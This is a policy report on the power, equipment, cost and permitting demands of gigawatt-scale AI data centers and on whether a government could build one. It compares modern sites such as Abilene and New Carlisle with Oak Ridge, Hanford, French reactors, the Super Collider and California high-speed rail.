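# Government capacity to build gigawatt-scale AI data centers, and the permitting rules that constrain it

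## What a gigawatt-scale site needs, and the ways a government can bring one about

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of specialized computers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest now draw about a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), of electric power. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images, permit files and company statements. A gigawatt-scale cluster is a site, or several sites linked as one, with a total draw of roughly 1,000 MW or more.

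Private companies build nearly all gigawatt-scale AI data centers. The five largest in Epoch AI's directory belong to SpaceXAI, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft. A government that wants its own, or wants to direct where and how companies build them, faces four constraints: legal permission, electric power, equipment, and the management of a very large construction project. How well it handles them depends on its state capacity, meaning its staff, money, legal powers, contracting skill and ability to sustain political commitment.

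### The parts of a site

The buildings are plain and very large. Abilene, the Texas site that OpenAI uses, has eight of them, with about four million square feet of floor space in total, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus*. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic trains and runs its models, covers 1,200 acres. Builders keep the halls close together because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly. Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* credits this point to the researcher Konstantin Pilz.

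A data center holds racks of accelerators, the chips that do the computing for AI. Nvidia's current product is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin accelerators (GPUs) and 36 ordinary processors. Almost all the electricity a rack uses becomes heat, so cooling is the other major use of power. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) puts cooling at 38 to 40 percent of a data center's electricity, but that is too high for the newest AI sites. Nvidia cools the Rubin racks entirely with liquid, and the water can enter at 45°C, which is warm enough for outside air to do much of the cooling.

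The site also needs a substation, which steps down high-voltage power from transmission lines, and rows of backup generators, usually diesel. Electricity can come from the local utility, from a particular power plant under contract, or from behind-the-meter generation, which means power plants on or beside the site that supply it directly. Connecting a large user to the public grid requires interconnection, which involves a study, an approval and new equipment. The Congressional Research Service notes that a data center can typically be finished sooner than a new power plant, and Bye gives ten years as typical for a transmission line. This is why so many developers now bring their own turbines.

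### A gigawatt in numbers

A site limited to 1 GW uses some of that power for cooling and loses some in its electrical equipment. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the site's total power to the power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for other builders. It also adds 14 percent to the AI servers' power to account for other computing equipment.

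For the racks, the investment firm Bernstein gives a rating of 220 kilowatts (kW) each, as 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, reported on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The GPUs account for about three quarters of that, at the 2.3 kW apiece in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*. The sum then runs:

```
1,000 MW / 1.2            = 833 MW for computing
220 kW / 72 GPUs x 1.14   = 3.48 kW per GPU, with its share of the rest
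833 MW / 3.48 kW          = about 239,000 GPUs
```

With the less efficient PUE of 1.4, the count falls to about 205,000. Bernstein assumes that racks use 78 percent of site power, which allows 3,557 racks, or 256,000 GPUs. Nvidia advertises 40,000 GPUs per 100 MW with its power-management software, or 400,000 per gigawatt. At Bernstein's power rating per rack, the racks for 400,000 GPUs would need 1.2 GW on their own, so Nvidia's number works only if the software keeps them well below that rating. Something over 200,000 is the safer planning figure. Japan's national AI site, which Nvidia is launching with the firm Noetra, will have 27,500 Rubin GPUs, about a ninth of the example.

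At full load around the clock, the site would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, 5 percent of what all US data centers used in 2023. Real sites use less. In its cost model of a 1 GW facility, Epoch AI assumes 71 percent utilization, which would bring the example down to about 6.2 TWh. At the model's average price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $520 million a year, only around 7 percent of the yearly cost of owning and running the site. Most of the rest is the cost of the capital.

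Epoch AI puts that capital at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings, cooling and utility works. For the 833 MW in the example, that is $21.7 billion for servers and networks and $10 billion for the rest. In June 2026, Bernstein estimated $47.3 billion for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin. 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026) reports that by October Bernstein had cut its estimated price of a rack from $9.1 million to $7.52 million, mainly because it had revised its memory forecasts. Its estimates for different accelerators then ranged from $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt, with Vera Rubin the most expensive. If the rack count stayed the same, racks make up about $26.7 billion of the $39.5 billion.

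The two estimates differ by about a quarter on the total, but in both, computing equipment accounts for about two thirds of the cost and everything else for one third. Neither total includes a power plant. The GPUs alone cost about $13 billion at the $55,000 each that Bernstein assumed in June.

A state buyer has to secure a supply of equipment as well as the money to pay for it. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia took in $20 billion from Vera Rubin in the product's first quarter on sale. The racks for one gigawatt would cost more than that, even if part of the price goes to other suppliers. A government with the money would still have to get ahead of customers who ordered earlier.

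### Abilene and New Carlisle

Two private sites show what experienced builders achieve. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe puts up the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. At New Carlisle, Anthropic uses Trainium2 chips that Amazon designed and owns. The dates and capacities below come mainly from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). "Computing power" excludes cooling and losses.

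| | Abilene | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing began | May 2024 | February 2024 |
| First buildings in operation | September 2025, after 16 months | June 2025 by estimate, after 16 months; confirmed in October |
| Latest confirmed by the company | 6 of 8 buildings, 618 MW of computing power (September 2026) | 7 of the first 18 buildings, about 398 MW (November 2026) |
| Epoch AI's latest estimate | 8 buildings, 824 MW, $31.2 billion (November 2026) | 18 buildings, 1,037 MW, $39.3 billion (October 2026) |
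| Further plans | none at this site in the estimate | 32 buildings, 1,925 MW, $72.9 billion (early 2028) |

The gap between confirmed and estimated capacity at New Carlisle is large. Epoch AI inferred when several buildings opened from when their roofs were finished. According to a later Amazon statement carried by the industry directory Baxtel, seven buildings on the north campus were running in November 2026, and two more were due in the first half of 2027. Baxtel also reports that eight buildings on the south campus were to come online within weeks and a ninth in early 2027. By that account, New Carlisle had not yet reached a gigawatt when Epoch AI ranked it the world's largest AI data center. Amazon's statement seems the better evidence, since a finished roof doesn't show whether the computers are on.

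Abilene is the clearer example. Epoch AI estimates that each building draws 147 MW in total, so six buildings draw about 880 MW and the site passes 1 GW only with the seventh. Epoch AI expects the last two in early November 2026, 29 months after land clearing. Crusoe had planned to finish in mid-2026. w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* reports that the project employed about 7,000 tradespeople at one point.

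These dates understate how long the process takes because they leave out earlier work. Abilene had had a 200 MW substation since 2022, and Crusoe built gas turbines rather than wait for the grid to supply the rest of the power. According to the market tracker Cleanview, it applied for an air permit for the turbines in January 2025 and had finished 360 MW of them a year later. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates a median of 24 months from project approval to running chips for a major US data center, against 42 in Germany, but these estimates also exclude the planning and land permits that come first. It puts Abilene's first phase at 13 months, three fewer than Epoch AI does, probably because it counts only until the power comes on, not until the building is in full operation. A government starting with bare land and no substation should expect to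 need longer than any of these figures.

The dollar figures are less reliable than the dates. Epoch AI multiplies its estimate of computing power by the same $38 billion per gigawatt at both sites, whatever chips they hold, so its totals are the worked example scaled to each site's size, not a record of spending. Amazon's public figure for New Carlisle is $11 billion, which appeared in DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) and which local television was still repeating in ABC57's *AWS opens doors to $11 billion data center campus*. That is close to the $12.4 billion that Epoch AI's rates would give for construction alone at 1,037 MW, so it probably leaves out the chips. If so, a treasury that budgeted $11 billion would be short by about two thirds.

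Delays quickly make an AI data center less competitive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading machines doubles every nine months. If that pace holds, a site that opens 18 months late will have a quarter of the performance its planners intended, relative to the leading machines.

### Who permits what

No single permit covers a US data center, and different levels of government approve different parts of the project. Cities and counties decide on zoning and building permits. St. Joseph County, for example, approved Amazon's north campus in August 2024. States issue most of the environmental permits, often under federal laws that they administer, including air permits for turbines and diesel generators under the Clean Air Act and wastewater permits under the Clean Water Act. States and localities also decide the routes of most transmission lines, while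 the utility or grid operator handles interconnection under state or federal rules. At the federal level, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves interstate gas pipelines and many hydropower plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and the Army Corps of Engineers permits construction in many wetlands and rivers. Any building, pipe or line on federal land needs the consent of the agency that manages the land. These federal decisions can trigger the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the 1970 law that requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act.

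A company that builds on private land and buys power from the grid may therefore need little or nothing directly from the federal government. When a federal agency builds, funds or leases a site, it makes a federal decision from the start, which may trigger a review that the company would have avoided.

### Five roles for a government

A government can take part in several ways, and the demands on it differ greatly.

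- Owner and operator: the state buys the land and the chips, builds the site and runs it, which takes $30 billion to $40 billion, engineers of its own, and money for new computers every four to six years.
- Owner with a contractor: the state pays for the plant and a private firm builds or runs it (government-owned, contractor-operated), which takes the same money and officials who can choose, instruct and supervise the firm.
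- Landlord: the state leases public land to a developer, which takes a site with power within reach and an agency that can settle a lease and its environmental review quickly.
- Financier or anchor customer: the state lends, guarantees loans or promises to buy computing for years ahead, which takes authority for long commitments and people who can judge how fast the chips will lose their value.
- Regulator: the state shortens approvals for private builders, or compels utilities and suppliers to serve a project first, which takes legal power and political support that outlasts lawsuits and elections.

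Phillips-Robins and colleagues would rather governments act as regulators than spend public money on an already lucrative industry. They recommend creating fast-track reviews, reforming the queues for grid connection and encouraging production of scarce equipment. This fits their financial model, in which a one-year delay to a 100 MW site in the United States destroys about $550 million of value, compared with $441 million for a doubling of electricity prices and $338 million for the loss of typical state tax breaks. Computing equipment makes up most of the budget and costs about the same everywhere, so only an enormous subsidy would change where a company builds.

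That argument is convincing for a government that wants data centers on its soil, but less so for one that wants to decide what the chips do, because a faster permit leaves the company in charge of the site. A government can gain control by owning the site, signing a contract that reserves capacity for the state, or using compulsion. Congress is considering a modest form of compulsion in H.R. 5927, a House bill that would amend the Defense Production Act of 1950 to speed up power plants, transmission lines and fuel supply for AI projects that the government designates as critical. The bill addresses the power constraint, but whoever owns the site would still have to buy 200,000 accelerators and manage several thousand builders.

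## The atomic plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, 1942 to 1945

The US government has quickly built and owned very large industrial plants before. Between 1942 and 1945, the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to make an atomic bomb, built factories and reactors on farmland in Tennessee and desert in Washington State. Some proposals for a national AI project now borrow its name. The Army kept detailed records of the work, so it's possible to check which powers and resources the speed depended on.

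An atomic bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium, and in 1942 nobody could make either in quantity. Uranium-235 makes up less than one percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. The Army built two main plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate it. K-25 pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers in 2,892 successive stages, because the lighter molecules cross each barrier slightly more often. Y-12 shot charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones curve more tightly and land in a different collector. At Hanford, Washington, three nuclear reactors, starting with B Reactor, turned ordinary uranium into plutonium.

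The dates and acreages below come from official histories, chiefly the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, its *100 Area* on the Hanford reactors, and its page on Y-12. Costs come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* and include operation through the end of 1945. The peak workforce figure for Hanford comes from the American Society of Civil Engineers' page *Hanford B Reactor*, and the one for K-25 comes from a weaker source, Wikipedia's *K-25*.

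| | K-25 | Y-12 | B Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction began | May 1943 (power plant), September 1943 (process buildings) | February 1943 | August 1943 (water works), October 1943 (reactor building) |
| First operation | February 1945, in stages | January 1944, with frequent breakdowns | September 1944 |
| Land | 5,000 acres | 825 acres | about 640 acres, within a site of more than 400,000 |
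| Peak construction workforce | over 25,000 | almost 12,000 | about 45,000 for all of Hanford |
| Electricity | a share of the 110 MW that Y-12 left for the rest of Oak Ridge | up to 200 MW | from the Bonneville and Grand Coulee dams |
| Cost to end of 1945 | $512 million | $478 million | $390 million for all of Hanford |

The cost and workforce figures for Hanford include two other reactors and three chemical plants as well as B Reactor. ASCE's figure of 250 MW for B Reactor is the heat it produced, not the electricity it used.

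Brookings estimates that the Manhattan Project cost $1.9 billion through the end of 1945, or $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1996, so that is about $45 billion in today's money, a little more than one gigawatt-scale AI site costs.

The construction times look less exceptional beside those of private AI developers. B Reactor took just under a year from the first stakes to a chain reaction, or nearly 16 months if construction began in June 1943, as ASCE says. K-25 took about 20 months to start producing. Abilene and New Carlisle each had their first buildings running after 16 months, on land the developers had acquired. The Army had the harder task of building around processes that nobody had run at industrial scale.

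### Power from existing dams

The Army chose the Tennessee site partly for its electricity supply, which the Department of Energy describes as large and reliable. The power came from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation Congress created in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation and sell power in a poor river basin. Private utilities fought it in court for much of the 1930s. Reed's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* puts TVA's generating capacity at 1,493 MW in November 1942, when planning for Oak Ridge was beginning, and 2,507 MW in August 1945. TVA therefore added about a gigawatt across its whole system in 33 months, as much as one of the largest AI sites now draws.

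Oak Ridge used far less than that. Its transmission equipment could deliver 310 MW, and in August 1945, its busiest month, the complex averaged 269 MW. Two of the eight buildings at Abilene draw slightly more. Reed checked national statistics and found that Oak Ridge used about 0.9 percent of the electricity in the United States. The often-repeated figure of one seventh, which appears in the memoirs of Kenneth Nichols, the colonel in command there, and in the Department of Energy's official history (2010), is far too high. Nichols may have meant a share of TVA's capacity, of which 310 MW was about an eighth. TVA could supply Oak Ridge, but a full gigawatt would have taken 40 percent of its capacity at the end of the war.

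Even so, the Army generated some of its own power. At K-25 it started with the power plant, the largest steam-electric plant yet built, because generating equipment took so long to arrive. The Department of Energy notes that the plant was also a hedge, since the government could sell it to TVA if gaseous diffusion failed. Crusoe built its turbines at Abilene for much the same reason.

The need for electricity also affected where the reactors went. The Army had planned to produce plutonium at full scale at Oak Ridge too, but the site was running short of space and generating capacity, and an accident there could have endangered nearby Knoxville. In December 1942 an Army colonel, Franklin Matthias, and two engineers from the chemical company DuPont visited six locations in the West. They picked Hanford, where the Columbia River could cool the reactors and the Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams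 could power the pumps. The federal government had begun building both dams in 1933 for other purposes. A timetable for the atomic plants that starts in 1942 leaves out that decade of public construction, much as Abilene's timetable leaves out the substation that was already there.

### Command, materials and land

The project's first months under the Army went badly. Colonel James Marshall, the first officer in charge, put off buying the Tennessee site pending further study, and nobody had the authority to settle disagreements between the Army and the civilian scientists. On September 17, 1942, the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days, according to the Department of Energy, Groves had acted to obtain the site and secured a higher priority for materials. A small committee from the Army, the Navy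 and the wartime science office supervised him, and the White House backed him.

Groves used this authority mostly to set deadlines, which settled arguments quickly but could not prevent delays with untested machinery. In October he gave the scientists in Chicago a week to agree on a reactor design, arguing that even a wrong decision was better than none. In January 1943 he told the stunned contractors for Y-12 that their first "racetrack", a ring of 96 separation tanks, had to be running by July 1. It missed that date, and faults shut it down in December. The first four tracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

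Groves had a weaker claim on materials than is commonly believed. Wartime agencies gave each program a rating that determined whose orders factories filled first. According to the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, its rating was AA-3 in July 1942 and AA-2X in March 1943, and reached AA-1 only in July 1944. Officials kept the rating level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. The District's main advantage was that it could assign the emergency rating of AAA to particular orders when it could justify doing so. Copper was so scarce that the Treasury lent 14,700 tons of silver for Y-12's magnets. Shortages of electronic tubes, generators and regulators still persisted, and the Department of Energy calls them the most serious threat to Groves's deadline.

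Much of the purchasing followed ordinary good practice. At Hanford, the Manhattan District (1946) counted about 47,000 purchase orders by the main contractor and 7,200 by the government. Buyers ordered items with long delivery times, such as structural steel, as soon as the design allowed, stored them until crews needed them, and split orders for similar goods among several suppliers. Labor was a bigger problem. Recruiters interviewed 262,000 people and hired 94,000 to sustain a workforce that peaked at about 45,000, because so many workers left the desert camp, which offered little to do.

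Land was the one resource that the Army could take without the owner's agreement, by using eminent domain and paying compensation. At Oak Ridge it used the fastest version of the procedure. It petitioned a federal court for 56,200 acres on October 6, 1942 and obtained an order for immediate possession. On November 15 it asked the first owners to leave, according to Manhattan District (1947). The Army then deposited its own appraised value for each tract with the court. The owner could withdraw up to 85 or 90 percent of the money at once and still contest the price, so any dispute was settled after the land had changed hands. Some residents learned of the acquisition from notices nailed to their fence posts, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia. Most of the about 1,000 families had left by mid-February 1943.

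Hanford was a much bigger acquisition, with more than 3,000 tracts and 2,000 owners, though only about 1,500 people lived there. The Army had more time and tried to buy land before condemning it. The Department of Energy's *Hanford Site Acquisition* dates the removal of residents from the core of the site to mid-July 1943, five months after the process began. According to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*, the Army also barred Native American tribes, including the Yakama, the Nez Perce and the Wanapum, from land they had always used.

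The landowners could not keep their land, but they could contest its price, and many did well. In the first Oak Ridge trial, in May 1943, a jury awarded $22,000 for property that the Army had valued at $15,000. A House subcommittee heard complaints that summer, and a review by local appraisers raised the Army's valuations by about 15 percent. Juries at Hanford often gave owners more than they had asked for, and 236 cases were still open at the end of 1946. The Army seized land to save time, and the higher payments made little difference to its budget. Its 1942 estimate for the Oak Ridge land was $3.6 million, about 0.3 percent of what it spent there by the end of 1945.

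### Contractors, rival processes and unfinished designs

The government owned the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, but contractors operated them and private firms did nearly all the engineering. At Y-12, Stone and Webster built the plant and Tennessee Eastman ran it. Westinghouse, General Electric and Allis-Chalmers made the equipment, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, and Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley did the research. At K-25, Kellex, a company formed for the project, designed the plant, J. A. Jones led construction with more than 60 subcontractors, and Union Carbide operated the plant. DuPont designed, built and ran Hanford.

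These firms worked on cost-plus contracts, under which the government repays a company's actual costs and adds a fee. Such contracts suit jobs that nobody can price in advance, but they give the company little reason to economize. DuPont took the work reluctantly, telling Groves that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible only under the best circumstances and that the chances were low. Still sensitive to accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War, the company accepted a fee of one dollar, offered its patents to the government and promised to leave the bomb business afterward. In return it insisted on full charge of the plutonium project at Oak Ridge. Scientists in Chicago complained that their laboratory was becoming a DuPont subsidiary.

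In May 1942 the scientific committee also could not tell which of four methods would work: gaseous diffusion, magnets, centrifuges or the reactor. It recommended pushing all of them toward production at once. The project dropped centrifuges in November, after parts kept failing from vibration, and in 1944 it added thermal diffusion, which the Navy had been developing. Groves gave the contractor 90 days to bring the thermal diffusion plant's 2,142 separation columns into use, with steam from the K-25 power plant. No single method produced enough enriched uranium in time, so the thermal diffusion plant and K-25 enriched the uranium partway and Y-12 completed the enrichment.

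Y-12 cost $478 million and produced the uranium for one bomb. Gaseous diffusion proved more efficient after the war, and by the end of 1946 the government had dismantled 15 of Y-12's 17 racetracks.

Starting construction before the design was complete, known as concurrency, saved the most time and caused many of the breakdowns. Groves and the scientific committee took the processes straight to full scale, skipping the pilot plants that a manufacturer would normally build first. Stone and Webster broke ground for Y-12 on February 18, 1943, a month before the design was final. At Hanford, engineers could calculate a reactor's cooling water needs from its planned heat output, so crews began the water works in August 1943 while DuPont was still drawing the reactor. DuPont released the drawings on October 4 and staked out the building six days later. The contract allowed for changes to the plant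 as research, design and construction proceeded, according to a passage reproduced in the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* (1943).

K-25 was the boldest case of building before the technology was ready. Its barrier had to resist a corrosive gas and have millions of microscopic holes per square inch. A third of the plant was standing before anyone had found a barrier that worked, according to Voices of the Manhattan Project.

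This approach was expensive. Roosevelt approved $500 million in December 1942, and the total eventually passed $2 billion. K-25's cost rose from an estimated $100 million to about $500 million, even though the Army had cut the most troublesome section from the plan. At Y-12, rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnet coils, a fault that a pilot plant might well have exposed. But Y-12 grew partly because in July 1943 the bomb designers tripled their estimate of the material they needed, and Groves doubled the size of the plant.

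### How far the comparison holds

Contractor operation is the easiest wartime practice to repeat today. An agency that wanted a gigawatt-scale cluster could hire an experienced developer, as Groves hired Stone and Webster, and would need only enough engineers of its own to supervise the work. But it shouldn't expect a developer to accept a one-dollar fee, as DuPont did out of patriotism and because of an old scandal. Today's developers have plenty of private customers who pay more.

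Concurrency should be easier now than it was in 1943. Data center halls repeat one design, and the equipment already works elsewhere. At Abilene the first buildings were running while crews were still finishing the others. The main risk is that chips or power arrive late and a finished hall stands empty. That is costly, but much less costly than building a plant whose central component does not exist. Because the equipment already works, there is also little need to build three rival kinds of data center.

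The project's secrecy is harder to reproduce. The Department of Energy calls it a blessing in disguise because it let officials make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics. Some political problems still arose. Tennessee's legislature refused to cede sovereignty over the Oak Ridge land, and in June 1943 Roosevelt, worried about food shortages, asked his cabinet whether the Hanford plant could go somewhere else. Groves briefed the Secretary of War that afternoon, and the plant stayed at Hanford. An official in charge of a public AI site would have to answer such questions in open hearings, with local opponents and competing companies present, and could not hide the site from satellites.

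The market for equipment is also very different today. In 1943 nobody else was buying uranium separation tanks or diffusion barriers. When Groves needed ordinary goods such as copper, he competed mainly with other parts of the war effort, and the government could settle the matter by order. A government today could use compulsory priority ratings to get accelerators ahead of other buyers, but every chip it gained would come from a private customer able to sue and lobby Congress. This seems the biggest gap in the analogy, because chips and servers make up most of a site's cost.

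Groves also faced no environmental review. NEPA did not become law until 1970, and in 1943 no federal statute required the Army to study or publish what its plants would do to air, soil or rivers. The project did take some precautions, setting up a health division in July 1942 and spacing Hanford's reactors about six miles apart for safety. But Wikipedia's *Hanford Site* describes early waste disposal practices as inadequate, with significant releases of radioactive material into the air and the Columbia River, and identifies Hanford as the nation's largest environmental cleanup.

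Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* includes about $340 billion, in 1996 dollars, for future cleanup, waste management and weapons dismantling across the entire US weapons complex. That is nearly 16 times what the Manhattan Project cost in the same dollars. The wartime plants account for only part of it, since most of the waste probably dates from the Cold War. B Reactor itself ran until 1968. At Oak Ridge, the government demolished K-25 because of environmental hazards and a weakening structure, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building*. Some former atomic land is now a candidate for AI campuses, but the department's cleanup office is still responsible for 107 sites across the country, according to the Tennessee television station WBIR.

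It is uncertain how much of this a review would have prevented. A review could have forced planners to say in 1943 where the waste would go, and perhaps to pay for better storage, but producing plutonium would have created the waste anyway. A data center leaves no comparable waste, but people nearby breathe the exhaust from its turbines while they run. The Army met its deadline in 1945 and handed the plants to a civilian agency less than two years later, so the consequences of its haste fell on later governments and the towns around the sites.

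## Three later megaprojects: French reactors, the Super Collider and California high-speed rail

The builders of Oak Ridge and Hanford had the president's backing, a secret budget and few people able to object. Peacetime officials seldom have all three, so peacetime projects are a better guide to what a public AI site would face. France built dozens of nuclear reactors in under two decades, but a later one took 17 years. Congress cancelled a particle accelerator in Texas after spending about $2 billion on it. California is still building a railway that its voters approved in 2008.

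The table compares the first and latest cost figures for the troubled projects. Inflation accounts for part of each increase, and the latest French figure includes financing costs that the first estimate left out.

| | Flamanville 3, France | Super Collider, Texas | High-speed rail, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | €3.3 billion | $5.3 billion (1987) | $33 billion (2008) |
| Latest estimate | €22.6 billion | more than $11 billion (1993) | $126 billion, for a reduced design (2026) |
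| Planned finish | 2012 | 1999 | 2020 |
| Outcome | connected to the grid in December 2024 | cancelled in October 1993 | under construction; first section due in 2032 or 2033 |

### France's standard reactors, and the one that came later

In March 1974, a few months after oil prices quadrupled, French prime minister Pierre Messmer announced a plan to move the country's electricity to nuclear power. Parliament did not vote on it. Électricité de France (EDF), the state utility, designed the plants, coordinated the suppliers and bought nearly identical reactors in batches from one manufacturer, Framatome. EDF paid mainly with loans and revenue from its customers, so its funding did not depend on an annual vote.

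Between 1977 and 1993 EDF connected 54 reactors of two standard sizes, about 900 and 1,300 MW, though it had ordered the first few before Messmer's announcement. This added about 3.5 GW of capacity a year for 16 years, enough on paper for three of today's largest AI sites every year. Repetition helped EDF finish reactors at a steady rate, because crews and suppliers went from one site to the next with work they already knew. The cost per megawatt still rose over the program, as EDF moved to larger designs and safety rules tightened.

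EDF added four reactors of a third design and has since closed two of its oldest. Batinfo's *Report of the Court of Auditors* counts the 56 older reactors that remain in EDF's fleet. EDF started building the last of these 56 in 1991 and did not start another reactor until December 2007, at Flamanville in Normandy.

Flamanville 3, a 1,600 MW reactor of a new type called the EPR, was the first reactor to start up in France in 25 years. Nuclear Engineering International's *France's nuclear ambitions face hurdles* puts its cost at €22.6 billion, including financing. In 2020, EDF estimated the construction cost alone at €12.4 billion, nearly four times the original estimate. French auditors considered even the 2020 figure unreliable and expected up to €6.7 billion more, mostly for financing, according to East Devon Watch's *How not to build a nuclear power plant* (2020).

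In *La filière EPR* (2022), France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, traces the trouble to the years before construction. It blames the complexity created by joint French and German design work, and a rivalry between EDF and the reactor maker Areva that the government did not settle even though it controlled both companies. Mycle Schneider, a consultant and longtime critic of the nuclear industry, described a "total absence of state oversight" at Flamanville.

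Lost practice probably explains much of the failure. In the 16 years between construction starts, many of the people who had managed the first program must have retired or moved on. Even for maintenance, the auditors want EDF to clarify how it will bring critical skills back in-house. The design can work, since a Chinese plant has run an EPR since 2018. State ownership doesn't explain the failure, because EDF belonged to the state when it built the earlier fleet.

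EDF now plans six reactors of a simplified design, the EPR2, to return to building in series. World Nuclear News' *French auditor warns of challenges for EPR2 programme* reports that the estimated cost of the six rose from €51.7 billion to €67.4 billion by 2023, years before construction. In January 2025 the audit court called France "far from ready" to build them and advised against a final decision until EDF had secured the financing and finished detailed studies (Dalton, 2025, *France 'Far From Ready' To Build Six New Nuclear Power Plants*).

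### The Super Collider and the annual budget

The Superconducting Super Collider was a US Department of Energy project to build the world's largest particle accelerator in a ring-shaped tunnel, about 54 miles around, south of Dallas. Thousands of superconducting magnets would have steered two beams of protons around the ring and into each other. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, followed the project closely in its reports. *Implementation of the Super Collider's Cost and Schedule Control System* (1992) describes a ten-year project due to finish in 1999.

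The Department of Energy estimated the Super Collider's cost at $5.3 billion in 1987 and $8.25 billion in 1991, according to GAO's *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (1993). By June 1993, GAO expected the total to exceed $11 billion. GAO's *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (1993) attributes part of the gap to $1.2 billion that the department had left out of its estimate and expected other sources to pay.

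Another part came from the way Congress funds projects. $8.25 billion spread evenly over ten years is $825 million a year, but the president requested only $650 million for fiscal year 1993. A project that gets its money slowly has to pay its staff and overheads for longer. GAO estimated that limits on annual funding would add between $1.6 billion and $2.4 billion to the cost and delay completion. The department's forecast assumed that all such limits would disappear after 1998, which GAO thought could be unrealistic unless the federal deficit shrank.

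Management was weak too. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) reports that in February 1993 the main contractor, a consortium called the Universities Research Association, still had no fully working system for tracking cost and schedule and did not expect one before July. The consortium's own documents identified $2 billion in possible cost increases. According to GAO, officials considered at least $600 million of that likely, against a contingency budget of $843 million. More than 80 percent of the work remained, including production of the magnets, which the consortium rated as high-risk.

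The Department of Energy disputed these findings, but *Pessimistic Report Issued by GAO on SSC* (1993), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, predicted that the findings would make it harder to win each year's appropriation. The agency had been more hopeful in April 1992, when Congress had provided about $1.3 billion. GAO's testimony, *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992), said that funding became more likely to continue as the investment grew. Congress cancelled the project 18 months after that testimony, with about 14 miles of tunnel dug.

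A public AI site would have to survive only two or three annual budgets, compared with ten for the collider, because its builders would spend most of the money within two or three years. Its supporters could also claim a military purpose, whereas GAO expected no direct national security benefit from the collider. But each budget would have to be much larger. Spending $30 billion over three years would require $10 billion a year, about 15 times the president's request for the collider in 1993, or roughly seven times after adjusting for inflation. If Congress stretched out the payments, the site would also lose value as its chips aged, unlike the collider's tunnel.

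### California high-speed rail

In November 2008 Californians approved a bond that included $9 billion for a high-speed line between San Francisco and Los Angeles. The estimated cost of the line was $33 billion, according to Railway News' *California High-Speed Rail 2026* (2025), so the bond covered about a quarter of it and nobody had committed the rest.

In 2026 the estimate for the full line, including an extension to Anaheim, was $126 billion, according to *High-Speed Rail Draft 2026 Business Plan* (2026), a review by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's fiscal adviser. Inflation since 2008 would have raised the original estimate to only about $50 billion. The $126 billion estimate assumes that trains will share more existing track and that other bodies will pay for around $10 billion of the work. The California High-Speed Rail Authority, the state agency in charge,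 estimates that the line would cost $231 billion without such changes. The first section, in the flat Central Valley, will cost about $36 billion, which is more than the original estimate for the whole line. Of that section's 162 miles, 144 would have a single track.

Environmental review took a long time, but it does not explain most of the delay in the Central Valley, because the authority had its main approvals for the section now under construction by 2014. It has had to satisfy both the California Environmental Quality Act and, because of federal involvement, NEPA. By March 2026 it had environmental clearance from San Francisco to Los Angeles, but it did not publish the draft study for the last 30 miles, to Anaheim, until December 2025.

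Land, utilities and permission from other public bodies held up that section. The authority signed its first construction contract in 2013, when it had almost none of the land. It had obtained more than 99 percent of the parcels by March 2026, according to the Assembly Transportation Committee's *Oversight Hearing on the California High-Speed Rail Project* (2026). California can take land by eminent domain, much as the Army did at Oak Ridge, but contested cases are queued in ordinary county courts, and the authority has asked for dedicated court resources to speed them up. Opponents have also sued over the project as a whole. In 2013 a state judge refused to validate the bond sale, and an appeals court reversed that decision in 2014.

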